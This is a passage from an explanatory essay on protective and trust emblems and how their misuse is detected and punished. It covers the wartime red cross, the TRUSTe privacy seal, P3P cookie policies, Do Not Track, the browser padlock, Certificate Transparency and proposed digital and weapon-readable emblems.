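The treaties do not specify who may authorise use of the emblem. According to Chatham House, an ICRC study recommends that a military authority authorise it for military medical services, and that either a military or a civilian authority do so for civilian ones. In practice, this often means the defence ministry and the health ministry. Rebel groups may authorise it for their own medical services, but Chatham House found no example of this. When the Free Syrian Army held Aleppo, medical facilities there kept using the emblem under the government's earlier authorisation.

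After a hospital is authorised to display the emblem, someone has to check that it remains entitled to do so. Military commanders are responsible for supervising the army's own medics, but the treaties do not expressly make anyone responsible for checking civilian hospitals. In 2024 the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement consulted experts, who concluded that most states had not made clear which authority authorises the emblem and which supervises its use in wartime.

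Enforcement against misuse is much more vigorous in peacetime than during conflict. Many states have detailed laws against misuse by pharmacies and other businesses and have worked hard to enforce them. In 2017 the British Red Cross asked the makers of the computer game *Prison Architect* to change the tiny red crosses on its ambulances. By contrast, the consultations for the ICRC's study found no example of a government authority stepping in to end misuse by a civilian medical facility during a conflict.

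Some authorities may have intervened quietly, since few governments would publicize that fighters had used one of their hospitals. But there are also good reasons to expect neglect. An official can usually get a pharmacist to take down a sign by writing to him, but armed men in a ward may refuse to leave, and the health ministry has no troops to remove them. If the men belong to the government's own army, the ministry would have to confront a more powerful part of its own state.

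Peacetime enforcement is still worthwhile, because people who see red crosses on shops every day may not learn that the sign has a special meaning in war. But it does little to help an enemy decide whether to trust a hospital. He needs to know whether anyone has checked that building recently, and what happened if they found weapons.

Chatham House recommends that states name the responsible authorities and write instructions for dealing with an accusation immediately, and that medical organisations adopt their own rules against misuse. If a hospital loses its specific protection, the party displaying the emblem should take it down. This is hard for a hospital director who disputes the accusation, because removing the emblem could look like a confession and would expose the patients, so someone else needs to examine the evidence.

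### Prosecution and discipline

Few prosecutions for wartime misuse are on record. In 1946 an American military court at Dachau convicted a German soldier, Heinz Hagendorf, of firing at American troops from an ambulance marked with the red cross, and sentenced him to six months. The Yokohama sentences were much heavier and came nearly three years after the voyage. The Danish inquiry into two chaplains in 2012 is a rare recent case, but it did not involve a false emblem. Chatham House says armed forces have sometimes "sanctioned" improper use, which presumably means they punished it, but it gives no examples.

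The International Criminal Court can try people for misusing the emblems in wars between states, but only if the misuse was directly related to the fighting and caused death or serious injury. If soldiers move rifles in an ambulance without hurting anyone, it is left to their own army or national courts to punish them, and these may be unwilling to if a commander approved the journey or the rifles proved useful.

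Publicising a punishment could help restore the enemy's trust, but an army may fear that admitting one violation will give the enemy an excuse to attack other hospitals. The repainting of the Kiowa avoided this problem because the British corrected the misuse before any enemy had reason to complain.

### A neutral body for accusations

Chatham House suggests that a neutral body, agreed on by both sides to examine accusations of misuse, could also help to stop the misuse. An attacker would name the building and the alleged harmful act, the body would send someone to look, and the hospital could then remove the weapons or show that there were none. The inspection would have to be completed within the time allowed by the warning.

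The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 already lets warring parties put neutral observers on hospital ships to check that the ships follow the rules, much as the Spanish officers did. On land there is the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body of independent experts that states set up in 1991 under Additional Protocol I. It carried out its first investigation only in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic who was travelling with international monitors. The commission needs the consent of the parties unless they have accepted its authority in advance, and it was designed to investigate past events.

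A hospital on land is harder to certify than a hospital ship. A ship's cargo changes little between ports, but hundreds of people walk in and out of a city hospital every day, so a certificate may be out of date within two days. An inspector would have to live at the hospital, with access to the basements, and someone would have to protect him. Each army might also suspect him of telling the other what he saw outside the wards.

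Even so, the offer of inspection would be useful. An army that sincerely suspects a hospital of being misused should want to find out, especially if the answer could avoid a battle in the wards. If it refuses an inspector who could arrive in time, its claim to be acting on suspicion becomes harder to believe. If the hospital's own side keeps the inspector out, its denial of misuse also becomes harder to believe, though it may fear that he will reveal the positions of nearby troops. Regular inspections could also show both sides more clearly how common misuse is.

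On 7 December 2026, at a conference in Jordan, governments adopted the ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026) on behalf of the 133 states that had joined a two-year initiative to strengthen respect for the law of war. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), they promised to support independent and impartial national and international investigations, in line with their legal obligations. They also said that the main problem was implementing existing rules, not a lack of legal protection. This is also true of the emblem, because the rules against its misuse are clear but often nobody has the job of stopping it.

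Supporting investigations does not by itself give inspectors the right to enter a hospital during fighting around it. States at war would still have to let them in, and some of those where inspections are most needed have not signed the declaration. Al-Monitor's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Israel and Myanmar were not among the signatories.

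The states also promised to review and adjust their support for warring parties according to how well those parties obey the law, and to do so consistently in every conflict. Keeping this promise could restrain an army that knows a hospital is genuine and wants to attack it anyway. A neutral inspector could only confirm what such an army already knows, but a government that supplies its weapons can threaten to stop supplying them.

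## Privacy seals, machine-readable policies and the browser padlock

Private inspectors have been certifying websites since the 1990s, but the websites usually pay them. Misuse of a website's trust mark is rarely fatal. Researchers can measure it much more easily than misuse of the red cross, because software can check half a million websites.

### A seal that was more common on bad sites

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit that let websites display its seal if they met its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's robots gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any software on offer to check it for spyware.

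| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 95% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but they were still less likely to be trustworthy than sites without one. A seal is evidence of honesty only if honest sites are more likely to have it than dishonest ones, and only 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

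A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot. Economists call this adverse selection. Careful inspection would deny the second site a seal, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman (2006) pointed out that issuers earn nothing by rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe revoked two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. TRUSTe's terms also forbade users to rely on its certifications.

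TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful one had to change something first. This suggests that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it kept out the right sites. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, was testing for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. For example, a test address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah, received 485 emails a week, but TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send. On this view, the seal correctly showed that a site met TRUSTe's rules, but visitors took it to mean more.

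Automated tests can also find more problems on complex sites because there is more to check. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse than non-members, though the result was less certain.

A stricter seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, seems to have done better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, though the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, which made approval slow. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

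TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He suggests that some users learn slowly, so the reputation the seal gained from its early members could help dubious sites for years.

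The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, eventually acted against TRUSTe itself. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The FTC also complained that TRUSTe had let its clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

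The company, now called TrustArc, still issues seals. In July 2026 it had 179 participants in a programme that verifies how American companies handle personal data from Europe, according to TrustArc's *Independent Recourse Mechanism Annual Report* (2026). It promises to check each participant's privacy notice within eight months of verification and has separate teams for certification and complaints. Of 98 complaints from Europeans that year, one led to a required change. That could mean that the participants behave well or that the company is lenient, but the report doesn't show which. TrustArc also offers a seal for responsible use of AI (TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification*).

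### False codes that browsers accepted

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2002. A site would describe its privacy practices in a machine-readable format, and the visitor's browser would compare them with the visitor's preferences.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a short version of these policies, written in three- and four-letter codes, to decide which cookies to accept. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. By default, Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers with content on someone else's page, if they came with no policy or with one under which personal details were used without offering a choice.

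Advertisers and other companies therefore had a strong reason to send a policy, whether or not it was true. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected short policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default settings would have accepted 98% of the faulty ones. A few web hosts with many sites inflated the total, and counting each different policy once per domain lowers the error rate to 24%.

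Some errors were typing mistakes, but others were copied. One invalid policy, "CAO PSA OUR", appeared 2,756 times, and Microsoft's own support website recommended it as a way around a cookie problem. Another, which appeared 4,360 times, came from a technical blog that promised it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The researchers' software detected no error in it, so the 34% excludes it. The researchers manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no readable privacy policy for half of them, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the code. The true share of false policies was therefore probably well above a third.

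P3P policies list what a site does, so leaving something out implies that the site does not do it. Internet Explorer therefore treated a policy containing only meaningless codes as a promise not to use the cookie for anything. Facebook's policy in 2009 was the single word HONK, and Amazon's in 2010 was AMZN. Google's began "This is not a P3P policy!", according to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013). TRUSTe evidently didn't check the codes either, since 134 of the 391 certified sites that used them had errors.

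Cranor (2002), one of P3P's designers, warned before the final standard came out that someone was proposing a policy that would get past the browser's filter with an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Ten years later, Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing the filter, as Engadget reported in *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012). In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone replied for Google that nobody could follow P3P and still offer modern web features, and that Google had been open about this. The English sentence in Google's policy was honest to anyone who read it, but hardly anyone would, and the browser accepted the cookie because it could not interpret English. Cranor called the policy deceptive for that reason.

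Internet Explorer kept accepting false policies however common they became, because its rule took no account of how many were false, whereas a soldier who hears of enough false white flags may stop trusting them. Companies therefore had no reason to fear that their cheating would destroy the protection they were exploiting. Microsoft added a strict check that rejected meaningless codes to versions released in 2012 and 2013, but users had to find it and switch it on, and it could not detect false policies written in valid codes.

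Someone had to compare a site's promises with its conduct to detect a false policy written in the correct format. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) acknowledged in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* that P3P had no technical means of making sites keep their promises, and they left enforcement to the law and industry programmes. Several months after the Google story, Cranor knew of no regulator who had announced an investigation into a false P3P policy. Microsoft has since removed P3P support from Windows 10 (Microsoft, *MSIEPrivacySettings element*), and the W3C retired the specification in 2018.

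### Do Not Track

With Do Not Track, the browser sent each site a short request not to track the user, rather than the site describing itself to the browser. Like a white flag, the request could not stop anyone who chose to ignore it.

Advertisers had agreed to honour Do Not Track requests as long as browsers did not send them by default (The Independent's *Microsoft turns off 'Do Not Track' as default Internet Explorer setting*). In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send them by default. Its privacy chief argued that people should make a conscious choice to share their data (Next TV's *Advertiers Concerned Over Explorer Default Do-Not-Track*).

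TechSpot's *Apache webserver patch set to ignore IE10's Do Not Track feature* reported that the draft Do Not Track standard required the signal to reflect the user's preference, not "the choice of some vendor". Roy Fielding, who helped write the standard, wrote a patch that made Apache, which ran about 60% of websites, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the signal protects nobody unless recipients believe it was "set by a real human being" (IAPP's *Web Software To Ignore DNT by Default Setting* (2012)). That October, the Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* called Internet Explorer's default setting "browser-manufacturer choice" and said that companies had no duty to honour it.

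Their argument has some force. Suppose 10 of every 100 users would switch the signal on themselves. If it starts switched off, a site receives 10 signals, and each reflects a user's choice. If it starts switched on and nobody changes it, the site receives 100 signals and cannot tell which 10 users would have chosen it. But this does not show that the other 90 are happy for companies to track them, since they may never have thought about it. MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* noted that many observers thought Internet Explorer 10 did meet the standard.

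The advertisers also had money at stake. Their trade association, the ANA, said the default would "weaken thriving business models". Honoring the signal would cost advertisers little if 10 in every 100 users sent it, but a great deal if all 100 did, whether or not those users had chosen to send it.

Fielding's patch showed that sites could ignore the Do Not Track signal from Internet Explorer 10 and still honour it from browsers whose users had to switch it on. Yet few advertisers honoured the signal at all. In April 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced that it would stop turning the signal on by default. Its privacy chief explained that sites could otherwise argue that the signal did not reflect the user's preference (MediaPost's *Microsoft Stops Turning On Do-Not-Track Commands* (2015)). The change removed that objection for future browsers, but sites still did not adopt the signal widely.

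By 2018 all the major browsers could send the request, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but the working group closed in January 2019 (W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*). Its draft closing statement cited too little deployment and no sign of planned support (discussed in Fielding, 2018). The advertisers' later conduct suggests that they mainly objected to losing the data, though Microsoft's default may have wrecked an agreement that would otherwise have held. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

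Privacy researchers, publishers and browser makers launched a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, in 2020. It conveys a narrower request, that a company not sell or share the user's data. Companies covered by privacy laws in California and several other American states must obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal.

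Colorado's rules also address the dispute over defaults. A browser that comes pre-installed on a device must not send the signal by default. But installing a browser advertised as protecting privacy counts as choosing to send the signal, even if the browser does so by default. Advertisers in Colorado therefore can't decide for themselves which signals reflect a user's choice. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that sends the signal.

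### What people thought the padlock meant

For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside a web address to show that the connection was encrypted, so outsiders could not read or alter what passed between the user and the site. The padlock was almost always accurate, but many people took it to mean that the site itself was honest.

To get a padlock, a site needs a certificate from an issuer that browsers trust, called a certificate authority. The basic certificate confirms only that the applicant controls a particular web address. A thief who registers an address that looks like a bank's does control it, so the issuer can correctly give him a certificate. Since 2015 a non-profit issuer, Let's Encrypt, has provided free certificates, which made encryption much more common but also removed a small expense that had kept some criminals from using it.

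PhishLabs, a security company, found padlocks on about half of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) in late 2018 and on 84% two years later. In its 2017 survey, more than 80% of respondents thought a green padlock meant a site was legitimate or safe.

Experiments had already shown how poorly people used such signs. In 2006 Rachna Dhamija, J. D. Tygar and Marti Hearst asked 22 people to pick out fake websites. The best fake fooled 20 of them. It imitated the Bank of the West at an address spelled with two v's in place of the w, and its page included a picture of a padlock that could reassure visitors. The following year Stuart Schechter and colleagues removed the signs of encryption from a bank's login page, and none of their participants withheld their passwords.

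In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant. In September 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a slider icon that opens the site's settings. By then more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted, so a mark for encryption did little to distinguish one site from another. Chrome still labels the few unencrypted pages "Not secure".

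Stricter enforcement by certificate issuers would not have kept the padlock off most phishing sites, because those sites had broken no rule about certificates. Google solved part of the problem by removing the padlock, which people misunderstood, but this does not help anyone recognise a fake bank website.

### How public logs expose false certificates

A false certificate is more dangerous than a misunderstood one, because it lets an impostor pose as the real site at the real address. In July 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on Gmail users in Iran, affecting about 300,000 internet addresses there. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but missed the Google certificate and did not tell the public. The spying was discovered in late August only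 because Chrome, which had a special check for Google's own sites, warned an Iranian user, who reported it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

Most sites had no such check, so Google engineers designed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Suppose a criminal tricks an issuer into giving him a certificate for a real bank's address:

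1. Before issuing the certificate, the issuer sends a copy to at least two public logs. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which is a promise to publish the copy, normally within 24 hours.
2. The issuer attaches the receipts to the certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject new certificates without them.
3. The logs publish the copy, and the bank's monitoring software finds a new certificate with the bank's address on it.
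4. The bank knows that it never ordered this certificate. It asks the issuer to revoke it and reports the issuer to the browser makers.

The main browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, so a criminal who wants his certificate accepted has to let it into the logs, where the bank can see it.

To prevent a log's operator from deleting an embarrassing entry, the log's software computes a short digital fingerprint of each certificate, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Any change to an old entry would change that final fingerprint, which the operator has already signed and published. Outsiders can check that each new version of the log contains everything in the previous one. Proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 fingerprints, because doubling 30 times gives just over a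 billion. An operator could still show different versions to different people, so observers also need to compare the fingerprints they receive.

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in public certificate logs that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, said its employees had created it during a test, and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec eventually admitted to over 2,600. In 2017 Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed that number. It then sold its certificate business, and by October 2018 Chrome no longer trusted any of its old certificates. The process was slow partly because many honest sites needed time to replace their Symantec certificates.

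Browser makers have since acted against an issuer without evidence of an attack. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Certificates with a log receipt dated on or before 11 November 2024 continued to work until they expired, so Chrome did not punish existing customers for Entrust's failures. The receipts let Chrome apply that date without trusting Entrust's own records. Entrust later sold its public certificate business.

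Like TRUSTe, many certificate issuers take fees from the sites they certify. But anyone can look for their mistakes in the logs, and a few browser makers can put them out of business. In the earlier arithmetic on cheating, this makes both the chance of detection and the penalty high. TRUSTe faced neither risk, because outsiders could not easily see how it had checked a site and no browser could remove its seal. Designers of a digital red cross for computers have borrowed the idea of public logs.

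Logs still help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large American network company. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025, after other people had pointed them out. It admitted that its monitoring had failed.

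## Protective emblems for computers and autonomous weapons

A red cross on a hospital's roof can protect it only from people who can see the roof. Someone who attacks the hospital's computers over the internet sees addresses and file names, and may not realise that a server holds patients' records. Pilots can also miss the cross in dust, cloud or darkness. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that many modern militaries aim with infrared sensors, on which a coloured marking may not stand out. With long-range weapons, there may be nobody near enough to the target to look for a cross.

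In the 1970s, the ICRC concluded that a visual sign alone could no longer give effective protection. The 1977 Protocol added light and radio signals, including a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night. The ICRC now wants a signal that computers can read, and some engineers want one that weapons can read.

### A red cross made of data

The ICRC's *digital emblem* is a digital signature, which is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It would mark computer systems that belong to the ICRC, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society, or a military or civilian medical service. In 2022 the ICRC found that hackers had broken into its servers, which held personal data on more than 515,000 people.

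The emblem would not have kept those hackers out. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool, so a hospital that displays it still needs passwords and backups. The emblem also creates no new legal protection. States disagree about whether data counts as an object under the law of war, and whether merely disabling a computer is an attack. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that these disputes hardly matter for hospitals, because the duty to respect medical services covers any interference with their work and so already prohibits deleting patients' records in wartime.

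The emblem is mainly for attackers who want to obey the law. In the ICRC's example, one state's malware is spreading through the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The state's scouts find that some of the infected systems carry the emblem and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to leave those systems alone. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals become more important as cyber operations become more automated.

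On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national societies have already tested it, but further testing will take several years and nobody yet knows what it will cost. States would also have to write the emblem into law, by amending a technical annex to the 1977 Protocol or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

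The technical standard is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation that writes internet standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The group's charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, sets out three documents to complete in strict order: the requirements, the architecture and the protocol. The group planned to call for final comments on the requirements in November 2025, but it was still revising them in July 2026. Rosenberg's *Digital Emblems* (2026) offers some thoughts on the architecture but does not propose a specific one.

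### How an attacker checks the emblem

The ICRC chose a design called ADEM, short for Authentic Digital Emblem, after nearly four years of consultations, according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The computer scientists Felix Linker and David Basin introduced it in *ADEM* (2023). The steps below follow Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, a draft that expired in July, as IETF drafts do after six months, so the details may change. Suppose a hospital wants to mark the server that holds its patients' records:

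1. The hospital creates a secret signing key and a matching public key. It puts a fingerprint of the public key in a certificate for its website, so the fingerprint also appears in the public certificate logs. The hospital then cannot deny that the key is its own or show different keys to different people.
2. An authority, such as a government or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement. This states that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain internet addresses and cap how long each emblem lasts.
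3. The hospital signs an emblem that lists the server's addresses, a start date and an expiry date. It may do this only if the server has no unprotected uses.
4. An attacker who has found the server obtains the emblem and its endorsements. His software checks every signature, rejects expired endorsements, and confirms that the authority's endorsement covers the server's address.
5. The software then reports how good the evidence is and which organisations have vouched for the hospital.

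| Result | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Invalid | A check failed |
| Unsigned | Anyone could have written the emblem |
| Signed | The holder of a particular key approved it |
| Organisational | A named organisation with a registered key approved it |
| Endorsed | Another organisation has also vouched for the issuer |

Each of the last three results is stronger if the attacker already trusts one of the keys involved. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that is only signed with an unknown key. But a clinic that has no time to set up the rest in an emergency can use a signed emblem and send its public key to the other side by another route.

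An emblem forged without the right key fails these checks. So does a genuine emblem copied onto another server, because the emblem lists the addresses it covers. The expiry date limits how long an old emblem stays useful, and the example emblem in Linker's draft is valid for 31 days.

If the army starts running its own communications through the hospital's server, however, the emblem still passes every check, because the signatures prove only who made the claim of protection. Someone has to inspect the server to detect the misuse, and most states have not made clear who does such inspections even for painted crosses. A signed emblem does leave better evidence than a painted one, because it identifies who issued it and who endorsed the issuer.

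The attacker also has to decide whose endorsement to trust. D'Cunha and Vignati say that no international body will authorise individual emblems, just as none authorises painted ones. The endorsement on an enemy hospital's server may therefore come from the enemy's own government. An additional endorsement from a neutral organisation would probably be more convincing.

### Checking without warning the target

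A pilot can check a hospital roof for an emblem without anyone inside noticing. If checking a digital emblem alerted the defender, armies would put emblem software on every military computer to detect intruders. Attackers would then stop checking, even those who wanted to spare hospitals. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), the working group's current draft of the requirements, therefore says that wartime emblems need a check that the target cannot detect.

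The working group plans to publish emblems through the domain name system (DNS), which computers constantly use to look up internet addresses. These lookups often go through a shared server that hides which computer sent the request. But a request for an emblem would be more conspicuous than an ordinary lookup if few people made such requests. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that some parties may be able to detect a check for an emblem, as long as each design specifies which ones and under what conditions.

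Secrecy makes it harder to hold attackers to account. A prosecutor could show that an emblem was available when someone attacked a hospital's computers, but the hospital would have no record of whether the attacker had looked at it. In Syria, by contrast, the UN could show that it had given Russia the hospitals' coordinates. Even so, never having seen the emblem would be a poor defence, because armed forces are obliged to check for it, according to Fainchtein and colleagues.

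ADEM also relies on defenders running their networks honestly. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to cheat. A defender can give a military computer the address of a protected one, or route the military computer's traffic through the protected one. In both cases, the attacker sees a valid emblem and spares the military computer.

Their alternative uses a sealed area inside a computer's processor, which the computer's administrator cannot alter. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC installs its software there. Whenever a program on the computer opens an encrypted connection, the software adds a signed token based on a fingerprint of that program's memory.

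The attacker first has to plant a small program on the computer. The program connects to a server he controls, which looks like any other website. He knows what his program's memory should look like, so he can test whether the token matches it. If it does, his program is on the same machine as the neutral software, and the machine is protected. He learns nothing else about the computer from the cryptography. Since the software treats every connection alike, neither the software nor the defender can distinguish a check from any other connection.

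In the prototype, the tokens delayed the opening of each connection by about 144 milliseconds. Opening ten connections one after another would take about a second and a half longer, which most hospital staff would tolerate. Liskij and colleagues used a protocol-checking program to prove that a defender cannot pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, as long as the sealed area stays secure. Such areas have leaked secret keys before, and a defender with the key could clone the emblem. He could also mislead an attacker whose planted program he had discovered.

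A more basic drawback is that an attacker has to break into the hospital's computer to read the token that marks it as protected. The token could still be useful, because the malware in the ICRC's example has also infected the hospital before anyone checks whether it is protected. But the hospital would have to trust intruders to leave once they had read the token.

### A target list and a hiding place

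A digital emblem could help criminals and hostile states identify hospitals. The ICRC and the Australian Red Cross raised this risk with 44 experts from 16 countries, including former cyber operators. Most thought the emblem's likely benefits outweighed the risks, according to *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022). Capable attackers can already identify a hospital's network easily, so the emblem would help them little, but less skilled attackers might learn more from it.

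Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that when governments adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but "the opposite proved true". The record is less reassuring than that, because some medics in Vietnam and Afghanistan took off their crosses. An army also has its own wounded to protect and may want its enemy to respect the emblem in return, whereas a gang that extorts money from hospitals has no hospitals of its own. The coming trials could test whether digital emblems attract attacks by putting them on half of a set of similar decoy servers and comparing the number of break-ins.

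Fainchtein and colleagues want hospitals to be able to remove an emblem without leaving any trace that it was there. ADEM seems to fall short of this, because the certificate logs permanently record that an organisation registered a key, though not which computers the organisation marked. Someone who saves a copy of an emblem could also keep presenting it after the hospital withdraws it, at least until it expires.

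The other main objection is that armies will use the emblem to shield their own military computers. Rodenhäuser and colleagues reply that painted crosses carry the same risk and that the law widely prohibits their misuse, but they concede that misuse could spread faster and further online. A dishonest ministry could issue emblems for 120 military servers in an afternoon. If 1,000 hospital servers also had emblems, nearly 11% of all emblems would be false, which was enough to end restraint in the earlier example. ADEM would let attackers stop trusting that ministry's endorsements, but its real hospitals would then need another endorser.

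Gisel says that once the digital emblem is part of the law, states will have to punish its misuse, just as they must punish misuse of the red cross. That is a good reason to settle the law before the emblem is widely used.

### Who else may use the standard

The IETF's work started late partly because people disagreed about whom the emblem was for. The IETF's early draft, *Digital Emblems* (2024), covered diplomatic pouches and trademarks as well as the red cross. According to Ermert's *DIEM*, Red Cross representatives at a meeting in Dublin later that year wanted other groups to handle any use that international law does not protect. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, objected that the IETF does not write standards for individual organisations. A former head of editorial safety at Reuters had already asked for emblems on journalists'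 equipment.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union worried that marking physical goods too would make the task unmanageable. He asked whether an emblem on an encrypted connection would protect the website, the data passing through the connection or the computer.

The charter is a compromise. The group will start with emblems tied to internet domain names and leave out those read at close range, such as QR codes. But its list of possible uses now includes the press, UN peacekeepers, civil aircraft, protected wetlands, hazardous waste and wooden pallets. Fainchtein and colleagues say that one use's requirements must not constrain another, so customs officers can have a record of each check and armies can still check emblems in secret.

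A broad standard could weaken the red cross if operators came to see emblems as routine paperwork. It could also help, because software companies are more likely to support a standard with many users, and an attacker checking for an emblem would attract less attention among thousands of other lookups. The danger seems manageable as long as software clearly distinguishes hospitals from pallets and applies the stricter authorisation rules to hospitals.

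### A signal for missiles and drones

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes an emblem that weapons could detect with several kinds of sensor. Hinck is a member of the German armed forces' medical staff, and his co-authors work at the forces' university in Hamburg. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would use the signal and its own satellite-derived position to work out where the hospital was, then look up that location in a database of protected sites. If it found a match, it would send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag replied correctly, the weapon would break off the attack.

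Each step makes cheating harder but also adds something that can fail. The weapon may be unable to reach the database, in which case Hinck and colleagues suggest asking a human. They give the range of radio tags with their own power supply as a few metres to several kilometres, and a missile flying at 250 metres per second would reach a tag 2 kilometres away in eight seconds. A simple tag may also have too little memory to store proof that it is genuine, because it holds about one kilobyte and a standard digital certificate takes up one or two.

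Wounded soldiers and medics on the move cannot carry radar transmitters, so Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This seems unworkable because soldiers would have good reason to remove a tag that marked them as targets, and every army would have to fit tags to its existing rifles. A medic who carried a pistol to defend his patients would also look like a combatant.

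Hinck and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to train software on drone footage to recognise wounded or surrendering people from their posture, using ordinary and thermal cameras. The software would have to tell a wounded man lying in a ditch from a soldier lying in ambush. They did not test any part of their proposal.

They acknowledge the risk of misuse. A signal that automatically stops missiles would be more useful to a cheat than a red cross on a building, and harder to expose. Most people could probably spot a red cross on a building that plainly was not a hospital, but nobody can see or photograph a radio signal. A drone may also turn away without reporting the reason to its operators, who then could not investigate whether the signal was genuine. An enemy could jam a real hospital's signal, and an army could switch off its own weapons' detectors and blame a software fault.

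Hinck and colleagues therefore want a central authority, preferably the ICRC, to issue and revoke emblems, but the ICRC insists that no central body should control the digital emblem. They also suggest that the authority could revoke every emblem belonging to a side that cheats. This would deter misuse, but it would leave honest hospitals on that side unable to show weapons that they are protected. Revoking only the misused emblem would be fairer to those hospitals' patients.

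### Recognising a red cross or a surrender

Devitt and colleagues start from human error, which caused most of the more than 2,000 incidents in a study they cite of military operations that harmed civilians. In 2015, American forces attacked an MSF hospital in Afghanistan even though it was on their list of sites not to strike. Software that recognised hospitals might have alerted the crew.

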